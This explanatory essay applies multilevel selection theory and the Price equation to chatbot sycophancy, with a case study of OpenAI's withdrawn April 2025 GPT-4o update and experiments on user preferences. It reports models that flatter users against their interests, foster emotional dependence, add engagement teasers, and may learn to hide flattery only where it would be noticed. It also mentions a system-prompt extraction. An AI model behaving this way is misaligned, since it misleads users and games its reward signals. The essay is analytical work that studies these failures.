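# Conversation-level engagement and firm-level reputation as conflicting pressures on AI behavior

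## How selection can act on conversations and on companies at once

Companies that offer AI chatbots revise them every few weeks or months, based partly on how users react. If users rate a certain kind of reply highly, or come back more often after getting it, the next version will probably produce more replies of that kind. Some behaviors that do well on this measure can also drive away business customers, lead to lawsuits and new regulation, and damage the company's public reputation. Do these harms limit the behaviors, or do the behaviors spread anyway because millions of user reactions come in every day and the harms come later?

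Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet before it goes to a client, and the formula for sales tax is wrong. The chatbot praises the layout, says the sheet is ready to send, and leaves the formula unchanged. The worker is pleased, clicks the thumbs-up, and uses the chatbot again the next day. Three weeks later the client finds the error, and the worker's employer, which pays for four hundred accounts, cancels the contract. The chatbot company adds the thumbs-up to its data on which replies are good, but the cancellation goes to its sales department, where nobody can trace it to that reply.

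Researchers call the behavior in this example sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Politeness and praise for good work are not sycophancy. Other behaviors raise the same problem. For instance, a chatbot can foster an emotional attachment that makes leaving or losing the chatbot distressing, and a user with such an attachment returns often.

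At the conversation (lower) level, a behavior succeeds if users rate it well, keep talking or return. At the firm (higher) level, a company gains or loses customers, money, legal standing and public trust because of how its models behave. The flattering reply in the example succeeded at the conversation level but failed at the firm level.

Biologists have argued about similar problems for well over half a century. They call the general case multilevel selection, which means selection acting at once on units and on the groups that contain them, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, a cancer cell that divides faster than its neighbors outcompetes them but harms the body. Their work is useful here because it gives fairly exact answers about when each level prevails.

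### Models, copies and companies

At the lower level, the things that vary and leave descendants are models and their behaviors, not conversations. A conversation leaves a record, such as a rating or the user's return the next morning, and the company uses millions of these records to decide what to do with its models.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer preparing an update often has several candidate models, all built from the same earlier model but trained on different data or with different settings. One candidate may produce more praise than the others, and another may produce more objections.

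User reactions can enter at two points. The first is training, when the model generates several responses to the same prompt and a program gives each a score, called a reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high scorers more probable and others less probable. The scores may come from paid raters, from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, or from another model trained to predict what people would prefer. If flattering responses score even slightly higher on average, they become slightly more probable with each pass, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

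After training a model, a company runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The company might give the new model to one user in a hundred, leave the rest on the old one, and compare engagement, such as messages sent, session length, and whether users return daily or weekly. A model with higher engagement has a good chance of being released to everyone, and the next update then starts from its weights.

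Within-firm selection is the spread of a behavior by this route through one company's successive models. In between-firm selection, a behavior becomes more or less common because the companies whose models show it grow or shrink. If a company loses half its users, people across the market encounter its model less often, even if the model has not changed.

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), a replicator passes on its structure directly in replication, while an interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and thereby causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In a herd of deer, the genes are the replicators and the swift or slow deer are the interactors. For chatbots, the replicators are the weights, along with the training methods and rating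 data that a developer carries over from one model to the next. A candidate model in an A/B test is an interactor, and it interacts with its environment through conversations. One level up, a company in its market is also an interactor.

The same entry warns against the common mistake of inferring that entities at some level have adaptations because an interactor has been found at that level. Adaptations here are features that selection has built up and refined over time. If companies with flattering models lose market share, there is selection among companies, but the survivors are not necessarily well designed to keep flattery out.

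### When groups can outweigh their members

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the American geneticist Richard Lewontin gave one of the most influential statements of the idea that selection can act on things other than organisms. He reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so that what parents contribute to later generations correlates with what their offspring contribute. A population will evolve while these conditions hold. The conditions don't mention genes, and Lewontin remarked that the correlation could come from cultural inheritance just as well. If "individual" is replaced with "population", the same conditions describe selection among populations.

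Candidate models easily meet the conditions for selection. Companies plausibly meet them too, since a company that tolerated flattery last year is more likely than its rivals to tolerate it this year. However, a handful of AI companies may not form a population under selection.

Selection can act at both levels with unequal force, and Lewontin thought it would usually be weaker on groups than on their members. He started from a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which says that the rate at which a population's average fitness rises equals the genetic variance in fitness. Lewontin pointed out that the theorem has many exceptions, but he kept its qualitative lesson that the amount of variation among units limits how fast selection can change them. Units that pass on their properties unchanged therefore respond faster than units whose composition gets reshuffled, and groups are reshuffled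 more than their members. Fitness is also a rate per unit of time, so the level with the shorter cycle has an advantage. The birth and death of a population usually takes many individual lifetimes, and during that time selection among individuals can undo whatever selection among populations has achieved.

A group of cooperators is unstable for the same reason. Lewontin illustrated the point with a bank that is short of funds. Each depositor does best by rushing to withdraw, and if all of them rush, the bank closes and everyone loses. Teams within a chatbot company can be in a similar position. Each team that ships a slightly more ingratiating update gets a better engagement figure for it, while all the teams share the damage to the company's reputation.

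Still, Lewontin found two well-documented cases in which selection between groups had a real effect, and they show what conditions it requires. One involves a gene variant called *t* in house mice. In a male with one copy, about 85 percent of the effective sperm carry *t*, instead of the usual half, so selection among sperm strongly favors it. Selection among mice acts strongly against *t*, because males with two copies are sterile. Mice live in very small groups dominated by one or two males, so a group often ends up with only sterile males and dies out, along with its copies of *t*. The frequency of *t* in the species reflects all three processes.

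The other case is myxoma, a virus introduced into Australia to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Over the following years the rabbits became more resistant, but the virus also became milder, since wild samples caused less severe illness in laboratory rabbits that had never been exposed to it. Lewontin's explanation treats each infected rabbit as a separate population of viruses. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits but do not bite dead ones. Virus populations that killed their hosts quickly therefore went extinct at a very high rate before they could spread. On this account, the virus became milder even though a milder virus had no advantage over others inside the same rabbit. Lewontin predicted that introducing a flea that could spread the virus from dead rabbits would stop the trend toward mildness. Selection between virus populations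 had this effect only because killing the host soon ended transmission.

Not all biologists accepted that such cases were common. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, report that critiques by George Williams and John Maynard Smith in the 1960s turned opinion against group selection. Williams held that most supposed group adaptations could be explained more simply in terms of individuals. Maynard Smith's analysis suggested that group selection needs small groups, little migration between them and real differences in how often whole groups die out or reproduce. Lewontin himself complained in 1970 that theory was far ahead of the evidence. The evidence has since improved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that laboratory, field and breeding experiments found selection among groups extremely effective at producing evolutionary change. Experimenters, however,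 decide how strictly and how often to select among their groups, whereas the strictness and timing of selection in a market are not set in advance.

AI companies can undergo a kind of migration when they hire each other's staff, buy ratings from the same contractors and imitate each other's popular features. Their models will then tend to become alike, and a customer who leaves one company because its model flatters them will find much the same flattery at the next.

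### Cheating and policing in bodies and colonies

Lower-level cheating is a trait that spreads inside a group while making the group less successful, whether or not anyone intends that effect. Gardner and Grafen (2009), citing the philosopher Samir Okasha among others, explain that a behavior that puts its bearer at a disadvantage within its group can still spread if it helps the group enough in competition with other groups. Restraint in a cell is such a behavior, and so, by analogy, is frankness in a chatbot that loses a few thumbs-up for it. On this view, the conflict between levels is a matter of degree, and either level can prevail.

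Cancer is the best-known example of cheating. Lewontin compared it with wound healing, since both involve selection among cells. When tissue is damaged, certain cells divide faster, and feedback from the surrounding tissue slows them once the repair is complete. In a tumor that feedback no longer works, so the cells keep dividing and eventually outcompete normal cells. Lewontin described radiation and chemotherapy as additions to the environment that select against dividing cells and so lower the relative fitness of these cell lines.

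The feedback that stops a healing wound from growing is a form of policing, meaning any mechanism inside a group that removes the advantage of cheating. Bodies have other such mechanisms. Many damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some that do not. Most people live for decades without a fatal cancer, although Lewontin's reasoning about cycle times suggests that cheating cells should nearly always prevail, since cells divide in days and human generations take decades. Over a very long time, selection among bodies favored those with good controls on their own cells, and these controls now act at the speed of the cells. Selection at a slow higher level can restrain a fast lower level if it has had time to produce policing.

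In a honeybee colony, the members of the group do the policing. Worker bees do not mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays these eggs passes on more of her own genes while neglecting the work of the colony. Other workers find and eat most of the eggs, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

Honeybee workers remove each other's eggs, a behavior known as policing, which is usually explained by relatedness, the degree to which two animals share genes by descent. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if the two workers have the same father and 1/8 if they have different fathers. As Lewontin noted, a honeybee queen mates with several males. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons averages 0.15. This is below 1/4,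 so a worker that removes another worker's egg makes room for a relative who is, on average, closer. With only one father, workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, and this incentive disappears. Policing therefore arises most readily where it benefits the individuals who do it.

In a chatbot company, policing means launch reviews, evaluations and corrective training signals. In a launch review, staff examine a candidate model before release and can hold it back. An evaluation is a standard test, such as counting how often the model agrees with false claims in a set of prompts. A corrective training signal lowers the reward for flattering responses so that they no longer score higher than frank ones. All three work inside the firm and on the timescale of its model updates. As with the bees, there is also the question of whether the reviewers gain or lose by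 reviewing.

*The purpose of adaptation*, a paper on what natural selection can be expected to optimize, presents a theorem that the increase in average group fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness if and only if there is no selection within groups. Selection therefore builds groups as though for their own success only where policing has removed all internal competition, though it takes less policing to keep a harmful trait from spreading.

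An alternative to catching cheaters is to change what counts as success. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues from examples in animal husbandry, team sports and professional organizations that when rewards go to groups instead of individuals, members succeed or fail together and have less reason to compete with one another. A chatbot company could similarly choose among candidate models by contract renewals and complaints instead of thumbs-up ratings. But a renewal may come a year after the conversation, long after the company has replaced the model.

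### Two ways of counting a group's success

A group's success can be measured by counting either the offspring its members leave, wherever those offspring go, or the new groups like itself that it founds. These measures can rank the same groups differently. A colony that grows to ten thousand insects but founds no new colonies does better by the count of individuals than a colony of five hundred that founds three, and worse by the count of colonies.

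Martins and Nomura trace the distinction to Damuth and Heisler, among others, and use the standard labels, multilevel selection I and II. Multilevel selection I concerns how common a trait becomes among individuals, whose success is affected by the groups they belong to. Multilevel selection II concerns how common different kinds of group become, which requires that groups themselves persist, split, die out or found new ones at different rates. Martins and Nomura note that some theorists doubt these are always separate processes, but find the distinction useful for saying what is changing and whose success is at issue.

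For chatbots, it is natural to count members and measure a company's success by its share of use, because the public is interested in how often people get sycophantic replies. Counting offspring companies would measure something else. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded its rival Anthropic in 2021, so OpenAI has at least one offspring by that count, provided Anthropic inherited its habits. Such events are rare, and companies can grow enormously without them.

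### The Price equation

With the count settled, it is possible to say how much of a change comes from each level. The tool for this is the Price equation, a formula that splits the change in a trait's average into a between-group part and a within-group part. George Price, an American who had earlier worked as a chemist and science journalist, derived it in London and published it in 1970. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives for levels of selection, it reads:

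Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here the groups are companies, and the symbols have the following meanings.

- pᵢ is the frequency of sycophancy in company i, from 0 to 1.
- p̄ is the average of these frequencies over the whole market, with each company weighted by its share of use, qᵢ. Δp̄ is the change in that average over one round.
- wᵢ is the company's relative fitness, its growth divided by the average growth of the market. It equals the company's new share of use divided by its old share.
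- Δpᵢ is the change in the frequency of sycophancy inside company i during the round.
- E stands for the average over companies, weighted by qᵢ.
- Cov stands for the covariance, E(wp) − E(w)E(p), which is negative when companies with more sycophancy grow more slowly.

Cov(w, p) is the between-firm part. E(w Δp) is the within-firm part, and it gives more weight to what happens in companies that grow.

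*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) sets out the derivation, which takes three lines of algebra. After the round, company i has a share qᵢwᵢ and a frequency pᵢ + Δpᵢ, so the new average is E(w(p + Δp)), or E(wp) + E(w Δp). Subtracting the old average, E(p), gives the change, E(wp) − E(p) + E(w Δp). Since relative fitness averages to 1, E(p) equals E(w)E(p), and E(wp) − E(w)E(p) is the covariance of w and p.

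The equation follows from definitions, without any assumption about how companies or models behave. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues mocked it for this, comparing it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The equation defines selection in any domain, but prediction requires models with further assumptions. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection outside biology, notes that researchers have also used the equation for social and cultural evolution, and adds that chance alone can inflate the covariance. That is a concern in a market with only a few large companies.

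### Two invented firms

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the equation. Two firms each have half the market. The frequency of sycophancy is 0.2 in the careful firm and 0.6 in the flattering firm, so the market average is 0.4. Each model update multiplies the odds of a sycophantic reply against a frank one by 1.1. This is a reasonable simplification of training with a reward signal, because in a common mathematical form of such training, the optimum multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that rises with its score. Over one round, the careful firm grows by a factor of 1.2 and the flattering firm shrinks to 0.9 of its size.

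Average growth is 1.05, so the relative fitnesses are 1.2/1.05 = 1.143 and 0.9/1.05 = 0.857. The between-firm part is

½(1.143 × 0.2 + 0.857 × 0.6) − 0.4 = −0.0286.

After one update, sycophancy in the careful firm has risen from 0.2 to 0.22/1.02 = 0.2157, and in the flattering firm from 0.6 to 0.66/1.06 = 0.6226. The within-firm part is

½(1.143 × 0.0157 + 0.857 × 0.0226) = +0.0187.

The market average falls to 0.390, so the average user meets less sycophancy than before, even though both firms have become more sycophantic. This happens because a larger share of use is now at the careful firm.

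If the firms update their models five times in each round of growth and nothing else changes, the odds of a sycophantic reply rise by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, and the market average rises to 0.467. (OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year.) If the firms still make five updates but policing cuts the advantage from 10 percent to 2 percent, the average falls again, to 0.391.

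| Updates per round | Advantage per update | Between-firm part | Within-firm part | New market average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.0286 | +0.0187 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 10% | −0.0286 | +0.0957 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 2% | −0.0286 | +0.0194 | 0.391 |

The minus sign in the between-firm column comes from the growth factors, which the example assumes. If customers preferred the flattering firm and nobody punished it, it would grow faster and both parts would be positive. Whether sycophancy slows companies' growth is an empirical question.

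The columns also do not necessarily identify causes. Martins and Nomura stress that the two parts of a Price equation do not by themselves show at which level selection acts, because selection on individuals can also produce differences between groups. If some users of the flattering firm get bad advice and leave one by one, without having read a news story about the company, the firm shrinks and the between-firm part is negative, even though the firm's reputation did not cause the losses. To separate the causes, biologists use contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's success on both its own trait and its group's character. Applied to chatbots, it would test whether customers leave because of the replies they got or because of the company's general record.

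With those cautions, the result in the example depends on three quantities. The first is relative speed, the number of model updates that fit into one round of company growth. With the numbers above, the two parts balance at about one and a half updates per round, and two updates are enough to raise the average to 0.409. Rounds are long when contracts run for a year and lawsuits take several years, while an A/B test can finish in days.

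Differences between firms matter just as much. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, the slope is −0.714 and the variance is 0.04, which gives the −0.0286 in the table. If the two firms were closer together, at 0.35 and 0.45, and the slope stayed the same, the gap would be a quarter of what it was, the variance would be a sixteenth, and the between-firm part would shrink to −0.0018. A single update per round would then be enough to raise the market average, from 0.400 to 0.421. If all the companies flatter equally, the market cannot select against flattery, however much customers dislike it.

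Selection between firms also reduces the differences it depends on. With one update per round and fixed growth factors, the average rate of sycophancy falls to 0.368 over five rounds, then rises above 0.400 again by the tenth. By then the careful firm has about 95 percent of the market, but its rate of sycophancy has almost doubled, from 0.2 to 0.39.

Only the strength of policing acts on that drift directly. Cutting the advantage from 10 percent to 2 percent almost exactly cancels the effect of updating five times as often, since 1.02⁵ is about 1.10. With five updates, the average falls over one round if the advantage is below about 2.9 percent, so policing doesn't have to be perfect. But any remaining advantage adds up over many rounds, and policing can only cut an advantage that somebody at the company has noticed. If a review tests a candidate for dangerous instructions and factual errors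 but not for flattery, the advantage stays at 10 percent.

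## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's pre-release review had not included a test for sycophancy. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, a few days after a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later that year, employees gave newspaper reporters recollections that differ from the company's account on some important points.

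About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and GPT-4o was the model they got by default.

### How OpenAI trained and reviewed the update

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Its *Model Release Notes* list six general updates between August 2024 and April 2025 but do not identify the major ones. In the entry for August 12, 2024, the company wrote that users "tend to prefer" the new version but that it could not tell them exactly how the responses differed. When a firm selects among versions of a model, it can therefore favor a behavior that nobody at the firm has identified.

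Each update involves new post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into a chatbot. Staff first train the model on examples of good responses, then train it further using reward signals. These signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them in one candidate model.

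The April candidate combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each signal.

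Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a fifth of the total reward, the frank response still scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. If a second change shifts another fifth of the weight toward what users like, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62. Staff who tested either change alone would have seen no problem, because the flattering response scores higher only when user feedback has more than a third of the weight.

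OpenAI then put the candidate through its usual review.

| Stage of review | What staff examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk with it at length | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
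| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations were the only one of these stages that OpenAI described as able to block a launch, and they were not designed to detect flattery. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test checked for it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that research was not part of the launch process. The company weighed good metrics against the testers' unease and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

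### What employees told reporters

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, but the article does not say by how much. OpenAI's posts mention "usage patterns" among the results of A/B tests but do not mention whether users came back daily.

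If the employees are right, within-firm selection acted on the update at both points where user reactions can enter. Training on thumbs ratings made flattering responses more likely, and OpenAI then chose the candidate that users returned to most in the A/B test.

HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. It says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

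The two accounts imply different diagnoses. If the employees' version is correct, the people responsible for policing the model's behavior had identified the problem but could not stop the launch, so they needed more authority. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a way to measure the behavior, and more authority would have helped less. Both accounts could be partly true, since a discussion on Slack might never have reached the formal review.

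The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. That is fair in hindsight, but testers probably find something slightly off in many models that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how often that happens, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously it should have taken the testers' unease. A sycophancy test would have been better evidence, and it was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

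*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprint of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, traces the problem further back. People involved in training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two responses and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and that GPT-4o learned from their choices. OpenAI called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Daily users also rose, which one person who worked on the model described as a "wow" bump.

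The same people told the Journal that this success led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. By their account, the thumbs ratings added in April strengthened a pressure that had shaped GPT-4o from the start. OpenAI's two posts focus on what changed in April and do not mention LUPO, though they say OpenAI already used side-by-side preferences in A/B tests.

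### Why OpenAI reversed the update within days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. In Friday's release notes, it described "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds. Users found the changes obvious, and over the weekend they posted many examples of extravagant praise on social media. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

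By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

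A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the change. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his version, in which the old prompt told the model to try to "match the user's vibe" and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Changing a system prompt takes effect quickly but does not alter the model's weights. *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety report for GPT-4o's successor, acknowledges that system prompts have a more limited effect on responses than post-training does.

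The timing of the reversal suggests that public ridicule, a firm-level pressure, played a large part. Some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy before the launch, but the company released the update anyway and reversed it after the public had seen the behavior over the next three days. OpenAI does not mention its reputation as a reason. It says only that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and worsening ratings inside ChatGPT after the full release may also have contributed.

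OpenAI rolled back the update without a mass departure of customers, and lawsuits over the model came only later. In terms of the Price equation, nearly all the change was within the firm, as sycophancy in ChatGPT rose with the release and fell with the rollback. Market shares had almost no time to move, so the between-firm part was close to zero. Firm-level pressure could still influence the outcome, because managers can foresee damage to a company and act before it happens. In bodies and bee colonies, by contrast, policing evolved because groups without it had done worse.

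One possible reason the model pleased users in an A/B test and then provoked this reaction is that praise can seem sincere to people who see only their own conversations, but lose its value once others post the same praise for bad ideas. Goldman described a similar change in her own response. When she asked ChatGPT about ideas for an outline, it called them "a game-changer", and she felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on the April data. A simpler explanation is that most users liked HH moderately while a smaller, more vocal group hated it. An average over users would hide that group, but a public complaint can do harm even if most users disagree with it.

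### Do A/B tests favor keeping users over helping them?

HH's success in testing fits a general argument about A/B tests. Companies rely on these tests before a wide release because a change to one part of a chatbot often affects others. Retention, the share of users who return, is easier to measure than whether a response really helped, and it is more closely tied to revenue. Companies will therefore tend to approve changes that raise retention.

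An update can raise retention by making the chatbot more useful, but this is difficult. It may be easier to have the chatbot agree with users, end each answer with an offer to continue, avoid admitting ignorance, or encourage people to see it as a friend. If these changes pass the retention test as readily as real improvements do, they will accumulate.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That must often be true, since people tend to abandon tools that do not work. But if the employees' account of HH's return rates is right, users came back more often to HH, which OpenAI soon judged worse for them.

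The argument is limited by how little optimization A/B tests apply. A test that ends in approval or rejection supplies at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of eight candidates supplies three. With five or six updates a year, this is far less information than training gets from scores on vast numbers of responses. An A/B test can only select from behaviors that training or accident has already produced, so it cannot develop an elaborate strategy for retaining users.

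This limit offers less protection when training also uses signals of what users like. In April 2025, training had already produced a flattering model, and choosing it from a handful of candidates took only a bit or two of information. Testing is also becoming more frequent. OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025. Within a few weeks in January and February 2026, OpenAI made several adjustments to how long its models reason before answering, partly because it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

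### The milder flattery that stayed

In this case, firm-level reputation appears to have outweighed conversation-level engagement, since the update's flattery lasted less than a week. But the flattery was unusually conspicuous, and a milder form might not have provoked enough public anger to be removed.

There is evidence that a milder form of the sycophancy remained after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because the company did not want to lose its improvements in math, science and coding. In its first post, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", which could be true in comparison with HH even if GG was still sycophantic.

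OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for either version, so it's impossible to say how much of the problem the rollback removed. It later tested the most recent GPT-4o and the new default model, gpt-5-main, on a fixed set of messages designed to elicit sycophancy. OpenAI reported scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, where lower is better. By the company's own measure, the model that remained after the rollback was thus nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. It stayed the default for more than three months, until August.

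Less visible problems drew a slower response. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. That month, OpenAI and MIT researchers published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the suggestion was dropped for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

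A smaller example came in March 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to end fewer responses with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases invite another message, so they are what one would expect from the argument about A/B tests. OpenAI has not explained where they came from, and they may have been a side effect of something else. Still, the teasers passed review and reached users almost a year after the company had promised to examine behavior more closely.

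If companies penalize only the flattery that people notice, their training will favor subtler flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training a model against sycophancy might teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar concern in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, although he considered subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. There is no direct evidence that training has had this effect on OpenAI's models.

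At most, then, the rollback shows that public ridicule can lead a company to remove extreme flattery quickly. OpenAI eventually reduced the milder kind too, which suggests that firm-level pressure, or the staff's own concern for users, could change less conspicuous behavior given more time.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but that could correct for flattery only if users eventually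 tire of it.

OpenAI's clearest follow-up was a change in training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, which put a check on sycophancy in the part of training where the April update had weakened it. GPT-5 scored better on fixed messages, and in early A/B tests sycophantic responses fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. These are the company's own figures, the live results were preliminary, and a model trained on a sycophancy score can be expected to do well on similar measures. Mowshowitz agreed that sycophancy had changed in GPT-5's fast version but thought it "still isn't great".

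OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a problem in May, but tests for it took longer. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, notes that they were not available when the company launched its August 15 version of GPT-5. When OpenAI later ran the new test on that version, responses were acceptable in 50.7 percent of cases, compared with 97.6 percent for the version released on October 3. On a test of responses to users with possible delusions, psychosis or mania, the score rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent. OpenAI had built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not represent ordinary conversations.

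OpenAI has continued such testing. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health benchmarks with simulated users, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations for an incremental update, the kind of release the company had treated lightly in April 2025. OpenAI also withdrew a faulty version of o4-mini in June 2025, after less than a week, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The withdrawal shows faster detection of problems in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can detect flattery any faster.

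OpenAI has a weaker record on its promise to explain limitations. In the release notes, a June 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode has a section on known limitations, but several 2026 entries on changes to tone and style, including those of February 10 and March 16, do not. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch over sycophancy, because the notes have no entries for models that never reach users.

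OpenAI also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too influential. But in December 2025, when Google was gaining on ChatGPT, Altman told staff in a memo to improve the product through "better use of user signals" and set a goal of reaching the top of the LM Arena leaderboard. According to the Journal, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from the engagement they brought. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

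## Experiments on whether users prefer flattering chatbots

User ratings and return visits can make flattery more common only if users rate flattering chatbots higher or return to them more often. OpenAI employees said that people came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew. But that version differed from the others in many ways, and OpenAI has not published the test results. Two large experiments changed only the flattery and got opposite results. In one, people preferred a chatbot that took their side. In the other, they slightly preferred the less flattering of two chatbots.

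### Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also ran three preregistered experiments (they filed their plans before collecting the data) with 2,405 participants in total. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two experiments with 1,604 participants and reports a difference of 50 percent between models and humans.

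In the earlier version, the team measured affirmation by having GPT-4o judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done, counting only replies that clearly took a stand. On general requests for advice, human advisers (Reddit users and professional columnists) endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of such replies, and the models' average was 47 percent higher. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51 percent.

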